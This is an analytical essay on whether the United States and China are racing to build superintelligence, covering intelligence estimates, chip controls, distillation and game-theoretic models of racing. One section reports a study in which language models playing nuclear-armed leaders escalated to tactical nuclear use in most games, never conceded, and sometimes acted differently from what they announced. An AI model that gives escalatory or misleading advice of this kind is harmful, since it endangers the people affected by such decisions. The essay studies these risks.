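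Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. All of them had the same intelligence about China, but they disagreed about what the technology would do and how much time was left. Many wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

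### Language models as national leaders

Governments are exploring the use of AI to analyse crises, so a model's advice could also introduce a worst-case assumption into a decision. In the first studies, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

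Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much longer test with later models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The two sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew what had happened.

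At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out war, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. Threats also did little to calm the crises. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its own level of violence only 25% of the time.

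The models often predicted each other well, but their errors differed. GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, while Gemini predicted more aggression. Claude had almost no consistent bias and the smallest average error. In games against other models, Claude won 8 of 12, GPT-5.2 won 6, and Gemini, whose predictions came closest to worst-case assumptions, won 4.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal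 a real attack, but just before the attack it forecast nothing worse than a nuclear threat. A government that watches a rival show restraint for years could make the same mistake if the rival comes to believe time is running out.

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. When the stakes were high, Claude often did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor control over its own escalation, but Payne thinks it was deliberate. It was also hard to tell an adversary's plans from its mistakes during Able Archer, and the accidents in these games made that harder.

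Payne sees the defeats of GPT-5.2 in open-ended games as support for Mearsheimer's claim that others will exploit restraint. The scoring contributed to those defeats. Every game had to have a winner, so two players who wanted only to be safe could not both succeed, although they could in a trust dilemma. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, but one of them still lost under the rules. A model could also win a game in which it had used nuclear weapons, which few real leaders would regard as winning.

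The prompts pushed towards aggression as well. Some told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and they described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would advise. The large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful for designing tests, because a model that seems cautious in an open-ended crisis may not be cautious under a deadline.

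Training data can also build in a worst-case assumption. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a cyber exercise in which members of Congress played the American side. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes their opponent, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may be useful for practising defence, but it is a poor source for estimating how often Beijing would hold back, because a record of past operations omits the attacks China considered and rejected.

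## Estimating what Washington and Beijing want from AI

Past rivalries show how governments misjudge each other, but a decision about AI requires an estimate of what Washington and Beijing want. Political scientists disagree about whether anyone can produce an estimate good enough to use.

### Whether a rival's intentions can be known

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, he considers the ways a government might learn a rival's plans and rejects them all. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know of plans to use force, and they want to keep them secret. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because doing so would leave them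 exposed. They join institutions that forbid aggression, but nobody can make them obey. A state that plans to attack will try to hide it, and even a peaceful state may try to look fierce.

Rosato also raises a difficulty with sorting rivals into aggressors and security-seekers. A state that wants only to be safe may decide that eliminating its rivals is the best way to do it. So even if Washington correctly judged Beijing's goals to be defensive, it would not know what Beijing would do with a decisive lead in AI.

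In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato looks at periods when two powers supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. He finds that the powers were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security. Yet in those years Britain withdrew most of its troops and warships from the Americas. It could not be sure of American intentions, but it was more worried about Germany.

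Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato in a *Correspondence* in the same journal (2015). The most relevant reply is that a state does not need to be confident about a rival's intentions, because partial knowledge can be enough to change what it should do. Rosato's chapter *Against Optimism* addresses a related argument, that several weak clues can add up to a dependable one.

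How much reassuring signs should lower a government's suspicion of its rival depends on whether the signs are independent. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is an aggressor at 20%, then sees three reassuring signs, each twice as likely to come from a security-seeker as from an aggressor. If the signs are independent, its estimate falls to 11%, then 6%, then 3%. In the earlier example, racing beat simple restraint only above about 9%, so the three signs together would change the decision even though the first alone would not. But if one propaganda office arranged all three, they count as a single sign, and the estimate should stay at 11%.

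### What governments have looked at

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents to find out which clues governments used to judge their adversaries' intentions. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany, and how the Carter administration and Reagan's second administration judged the Soviet Union.

Leaders relied heavily on what they already expected and on how the other side's leaders came across in person. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and meetings with Gorbachev helped to change Reagan's mind. Other officials never changed their minds. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed even Gorbachev's major concessions, and Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan.

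Intelligence services preferred to count weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts sometimes argued in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then inferring Soviet intentions from the forecast.

Yarhi-Milo does not try to settle who judged correctly, but she concludes that leaders do not always assume the worst, although offensive realists think they should. Her findings suggest how estimates of AI rivals could go wrong. Analysts can count chips and data centres much as they once counted tanks, and can fall into the same circular reasoning. A president may trust his own impression of Xi Jinping, whom Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, more than anything the analysts send him.

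### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That plan is poor evidence that China intends to build superintelligence, because it came five years before ChatGPT and set targets for the size of an industry. *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, a student paper Justin Brown wrote a few years after the plan, found that the competition was not yet a security dilemma but could become one.

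Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China's public statements or behaviour suggest that it intends to get there first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

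Announced spending is also hard to reconcile with a Chinese crash programme in AI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, an American building programme of up to $500 billion. A month later Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing. These two announcements are not national totals, and construction is cheaper in China, but the difference is large even allowing for that.

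In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), John Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers, including job losses and threats to political stability, more seriously than Washington does, but does not intend to slow down just because Americans fear losing control of their own systems.

The best contrary evidence comes from Chinese laboratories. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to expect AGI but not yet superintelligence, though he thinks this could change quickly.

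Chinese laboratories are also close enough to the leading ones that a change of mind in Beijing would matter. Zhou Li notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026, title translated from Chinese) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth out of 189 models in an independent ranking. Rendall and colleagues can assess only what China does in public. A secret programme would need a lot of chips and electricity, which outsiders might notice, but its data centres would look much like commercial ones. The lack of visible signs should therefore make a secret race seem less likely, but not close to impossible.

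Chinese writing on superintelligence has become more open. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed a conversation titled *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

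Whether China is racing and whether it is an aggressor are separate questions. A state that seeks only security might race out of fear, and an aggressor would not race if it thought superintelligence was unrealistic. Most of the evidence above bears only on whether China is racing.

To estimate Beijing's intentions, analysts have to look beyond AI. Emma Ashford, in *Assumption #1* (2021), complained that American strategists assume, on remarkably little evidence, that rivals are bent on overturning the existing order. She called the question of Chinese intentions open. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan later argued, largely from official Chinese texts, that Beijing's aims are limited and stable. Critics reply in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026) that even if the aims have not changed, China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, as its clashes with neighbours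 show. This is a serious objection to any estimate based on statements. If a state's appetite for risk grows with its power, its conduct today may understate what it would do with a large lead in AI.

### Chips and distillation

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Biden administration restricted their sale to China, citing their military uses. A government would want such controls whether it was worried about China's army or wanted to keep China weak.

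The Trump administration later relaxed some of the limits. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and began discouraging purchases, and that in September the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. In December Trump announced he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

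Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips is one of the better reasons to doubt that it is racing to build superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably take every good chip it could get. But even an aggressor would want chip factories that an embargo couldn't shut down if it were preparing for a long contest, so the reluctance is better evidence of China's timetable than of its aims.

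Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated methods. Reuters adds that distillation could undercut the chip controls because it lets Chinese developers draw on capabilities American companies have already built.

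In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But Chinese developers published those models for others to use, whereas the American companies had tried to prevent the distillation of theirs.

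Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, distillation shows that Chinese companies badly want to catch up and will break a foreign competitor's rules to do so. Washington would learn more about Beijing's intentions from evidence that the government was directing the copying for military use.

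### How the United States looks from Beijing

In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The suspicion is older than the chip controls. Yarhi-Milo quotes a report from about a decade earlier that Beijing regarded American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Chinese officials may therefore have read the controls as confirming what they already believed, as Weinberger did with Soviet behaviour.

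Chinese readers who assume the worst about Washington's intentions can quote many American statements. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and the president's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that only advises Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But in November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, and his order compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. A Chinese reader will remember that the original project built the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

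Zhou, a Chinese writer, describes an American government that treats AI as a tool of national security, uses Stargate to consolidate its lead, and has discussed putting about 5% of the leading AI companies' shares into a vehicle of its choosing. He cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. But he also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, a "supply chain risk", and concludes that Washington is deeply divided over who should control AI. His reading is more careful than that of a planner who assumed the worst, who would see one coordinated drive for dominance.

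### Which evidence separates the two kinds of rival

An item of evidence helps to tell an aggressor from a security-seeker only if one of them is clearly more likely to produce it. The table gives a plausible reading of each item under both assumptions and a judgement of how well it distinguishes the two types of state.

| | If the state is an aggressor | If it is a security-seeker | Does it separate them? |
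|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 | It wants dominance | It wants growth and independence from foreign suppliers | Hardly |
| Distillation of American models | It will close the gap by any means | Its companies are catching up under an embargo | Hardly |
| China discourages purchases of American chips | It is preparing for a confrontation | It fears being cut off | Hardly |
| The *Qiushi* essay | It hopes to make others slow down | It is afraid of the technology | A little, towards security |
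| Chinese companies publish their best models | It wants foreigners to depend on them | Its companies need customers | Somewhat, towards security |
| American chip controls | It wants to keep China weak | It wants to keep chips from a rival's army | Hardly |
| American talk of dominance | It means what it says | It is boasting, or fears Chinese dominance | A little, towards aggression |
| Sales of H200 chips to China | It wants China dependent | It does not expect a decisive race | Somewhat, towards security |
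| Force or coercion against weaker states | It takes what it can | It is defending interests it thinks are under threat | Somewhat, towards aggression |

The published models and the chip sales are the most reassuring evidence, because a state that hoped to win a decisive strategic advantage would want to keep its best models and chips to itself. Zhou points out that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released the full weights of their leading 2026 models, so anyone, including an American laboratory, can study and run them. But both practices also make money, which weakens them as evidence of good intentions, and both governments could end them quickly. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, Washington would have a reason to raise its estimate of the likelihood that Beijing is seeking such an advantage.

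The *Qiushi* essay deserves a little weight as evidence of what Beijing wants, because the journal's main readers are Party officials. If the essay were a trick to slow the Americans down, it would also mislead the people who carry out China's AI policy. American politicians' talk of dominance deserves even less weight, because they say such things to voters whatever they plan to do.

The last row applies to both countries. An American analyst who counts Chinese clashes in the South China Sea as evidence of aggression should expect a Chinese analyst to count American attacks on Iran the same way. Neither record shows how the state would treat a nuclear-armed rival, since a state that uses force against weaker countries may still be careful with stronger ones.

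The public evidence suggests that a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is unlikely for now. The evidence is much weaker on what either government would do if it were far ahead, because neither has ever been in that position.

### Who gains from a hostile estimate

Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying for the race story comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's missile estimates in the 1950s are a similar case. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In March 2025 OpenAI, which was being sued for training on copyrighted work, told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost the right to do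 so while Chinese developers could train on any data they liked.

Some companies would gain from a milder estimate, including Nvidia, which has lobbied against limits on its sales to China and earns more if Washington believes that selling is safe. In China, when officials expect the United States to cut off supplies, Huawei sells more chips and laboratories have a better case for subsidies. If a government distrusted everyone with something to gain, it would have few informed people to consult.

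A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues allow that some people who promote the race story probably believe it. If a company would say that China is racing whether or not it was true, its claim should neither raise nor lower the estimate. Independently checkable evidence can change the estimate. The American laboratories have records of who used their models and how, so they are both the main witnesses to distillation and the firms that would gain most from a crackdown. A government could ask investigators with no stake in the result to examine those records before treating the accusation as a fact about Beijing.

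The estimate may also change the intentions it is meant to measure. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely believed. Later evidence of a Chinese race would then seem to prove the lobbyists right, and it would be very hard to tell whether they had predicted the race or helped to cause it.

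## Deciding whether to race

Deciding whether to race against a rival requires a good estimate of the consequences of racing as well as of what the rival wants. In the earlier tables, racing was slightly worse than restraint against a security-seeker and much better against an aggressor, but those figures were invented. People who disagree about racing to build advanced AI mostly disagree about the real figures, namely how much safety a lead would provide and how much danger a race would add.

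### The case for getting ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. In his view, a dictatorship that had it could conquer other countries and gain complete control at home.

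He also argues that a lead would make AI safer. The greatest danger, in his view, is a close race in which democracies and dictatorships rush through an intelligence explosion together and neither dares to slow down. A country well ahead of its rivals would have room to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his hope that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

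Suppose that at an ordinary pace the United States and China would both reach superintelligence in 24 months. If the United States speeds up and has nearly reached it after 12, it has a year to study an almost finished system before China catches up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons why supporters of racing might prefer that year to a slower approach. Researchers may learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying it directly, and the systems could do some of the research themselves. But if China speeds up in response and arrives after 15 months, the American lead is only three months, and the world has lost nine months to prepare.

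Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports slowing down within limits. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes in *The Race to What?*, argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

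Under Amodei's rule, the time available for safety depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is about three months, as the comparison of downloadable models in early December suggested, American companies could slow down by about three months in total. Anyone who wants more time for safety therefore has a reason to widen the lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

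If a well-meaning rival would be careless with superintelligence, that is reason enough to want to build it first. This case for racing therefore does not depend on maximin, or even on China being an aggressor.

### What the lead would have to do

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can be ahead in AI models and behind in robots or factories, and AI-driven drones need minerals, energy, manufacturing and trained crews. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and if it lasts beyond the next model release. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher and argues that Anthropic holds its beliefs about China on faith and is unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

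Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would stay obedient. That is not quite fair, since the first of Amodei's two reasons is that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. But the criticism applies to his fear of military domination, which requires the Chinese government to stay in charge of its AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. If progress is fairly continuous, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep. They judge that the leading companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so faster American research might speed up China's too.

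The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, partly by using smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

The United States could adopt ordinary safety rules without losing its lead over China, whether that lead is measured in computing power or in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific rules safety advocates want would cost perhaps 1–2%, while the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power. In time, 2% of a year is about a week, compared with a lead of three months. This is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason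 to reject safety rules, but it does not show that the United States could pause for a long time on its own and keep its lead.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake the country that started it, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

A country that is ahead can easily forget, when deciding whether to race, that it could be overtaken. At most one side can win, and if China is not yet racing, an American sprint might prompt it to start, and China could then win.

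A race makes loss of control more likely because advanced AI can be built faster if developers don't make it safe. Racing leaves less time for alignment research and diverts people and money from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to point out mistakes and for the two countries to work together on safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

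They also question the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to make AI safer, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. A lead would give a government time to be careful, but one that argued for racing because it feared its rival might find new reasons not to stop.

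### Racing to the precipice

The formal study of AI races began with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the precipice*, published in a journal in 2016. In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions make the AI safer but slow the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds the AI. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing.

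Suppose there are two teams. Skill and precautions both run from 0 to 1, and the level of precautions is the chance that the AI is safe. Enmity is at its maximum of 1, so each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both know that one is ahead by 0.1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.1. If it took more, the other team could win by taking fewer, and would have nothing to lose by trying. The chance of disaster is therefore 90%. With a lead of 0.8, it would be 20%.

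If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Knowing the gap in skill therefore raises the risk when the gap is below 0.5 and lowers it when the gap is larger. If all levels of skill are equally likely, small gaps are more common than large ones, and full information raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

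Enmity also affects how many precautions a team takes. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead can double its precautions, because the other team now benefits somewhat if the leader wins safely and is less willing to take risks. A leader who believes its rival is desperate to win will cut precautions even if it isn't desperate itself.

### When mutual restraint becomes stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would choose to be careful. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which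 represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 20%. One country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, accelerating is better whether the rival holds back (74 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 26), so the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 40, holding back is better when the rival holds back (60 rather than 44), so mutual restraint is stable. The threshold is 24, which is the 30 percentage points that a lone accelerator adds to its chance of winning, multiplied by the 80-point difference between first and second place. In general, mutual restraint is stable when *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

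A high *c* does not guarantee restraint. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the shared harm *c* whether or not it accelerates too, as both cells of the right-hand column show, and it gains 24 by accelerating. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to do the same. That chance must be above 24/40, or 60%, when *c* is 40, but only above 10% when *c* is 240.

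A government's view of its rival can also change the payoffs in the game. Abraham and colleagues assume that coming second is still worth something. If the government expected the winner to subjugate it, so that *B* was −100, restraint would be stable only with *c* above 60, and a cost of 40 would no longer be enough.

In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary AI. These returns can make restraint stable even when *c* is only 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone would, compared with 14 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, so a government that waits until AGI is close may miss the easiest time to agree.

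### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone with a good reason to race has a stronger reason not to. Gaining a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control to each new system. If humans did keep control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which would threaten the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

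The United States will struggle to keep its lead if China can steal American research, but keeping that research secret gives China more reason to attack the project before it is finished.

This argument works best against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. Someone who expects gradual progress could still want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Their argument also shows that racing is dangerous, but it doesn't show that racing is always more dangerous than letting a determined rival win, as their example of a 10% and a 20% risk makes clear.

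Katzke and Futerman expect restraint because, they argue, superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

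The threshold is that low because being left behind is worth almost as much as a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −100 instead of 0, a government would need to be about 93% confident in its rival. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race would be nearly as disastrous. If a mutual race were worth −90, with being left behind still at −100, the threshold would fall to 56%. The game would be a trust dilemma in all three cases, so classifying it as one does not establish how confident a government must be in its rival.

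### Self-interest and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control means a loss of *C* for both states. If the winner keeps control, the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how hostile the winner is. The result also depends on how uncertain the path to superintelligence is, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins when the path is very uncertain.

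For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | Low uncertainty (0.1) | Higher uncertainty (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 0.8 |
| Each pauses if it expects the other to | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Both pause whatever the other does | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 2.2 |

Assuming that a rival is more hostile raises the estimated winner's advantage. When uncertainty is low, raising that advantage from 0.7 to 1 moves the lowest threshold for *C* from 0.8 to 1.6. A government that put *C* at 1.2 would go from being willing to pause if its rival also paused to racing whatever its rival did.

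A state that would win 95% of the time at equal speed can pause safely even while its rival races, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a big lead lets the leader be careful. But the leader's caution may not be enough, because the weaker state can raise its own chance of winning from 5% to 19% by cutting corners. With low uncertainty, it will do so unless *C* is above 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues assume that losing to a rival never has a payoff below 0, while losing control can have one far below 0. A government that dreads both equally, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, has no case for pausing. When uncertainty is low and the states are equal, racing against a paused rival cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 18% and adds a 12% chance of losing control. Racing is therefore the better choice if the two outcomes are equally bad, however bad they are.

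The model understates one benefit of a moratorium. It assumes that one state still eventually wins when both pause, so pausing means developing superintelligence with complete safety rather than stopping. An agreement that stopped both programmes would also remove the risk of losing to the rival while it lasted.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher, and point to the safety summits and new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues find the Trump administration indifferent, which suggests that the trend can reverse.

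### The catastrophe that drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleakest conclusion. It considers two players who are close to having AGI and must decide whether to deploy it first. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other player. Deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both players equally.

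| | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 50 − 500 − 10 = −460 | 50 − 500,000 − 10 = −499,960 |
| Let the rival deploy | −500 | −500,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 40 | 40 |

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both rows, so a player gains 40 by going first no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Players will therefore deploy in some cases where they expect to lose by it, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 1,020, but each player will rush to go first if the prize is above 20. A worse catastrophe raises the 1,020 threshold but not the threshold of 20, so the suicide region grows.

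Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides not to launch a nuclear attack can usually expect peace to continue, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to wait. In the race he describes, waiting only means someone else deploys.

#### If the loser gets something

Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the second player instead received 40% of the value of a safe AGI, the leader would expect 30 from it minus the cost of 10, which equals the 20 the follower would expect. Neither would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the prize. Such agreements could work if the winner's advantage were mainly economic, but if it were a decisive strategic advantage, the loser would have to trust the winner to keep sharing.

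Bauschard questions how much a small lead would help, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If a country that finishes a few months late can still build, copy or buy nearly the same AI, it already has much of what a treaty would have to promise it.

#### If waiting makes the AI safer

The cancellation also requires the rival to deploy if the player waits, and with the same risk. If the rival isn't ready, the player can use the time to raise the chance of a safe AGI from 50% to 90% and then deploy, for an expected result of 90 − 100 − 10, or −20, compared with −460 from deploying at once.

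Waiting is now the better choice unless the chance that the rival deploys first is above about 92%. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one favours waiting: if the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold rises to 99%. Never deploying an AI this dangerous would be better still if the rival could be relied on to do the same.

Tan agrees that reliable monitoring could let a leader wait while its rival was far behind, but he thinks it could also set off a sprint near the end, when the slower side saw that it was about to lose. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a similar danger in knowing that a race is close.

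#### If the rival seems careless

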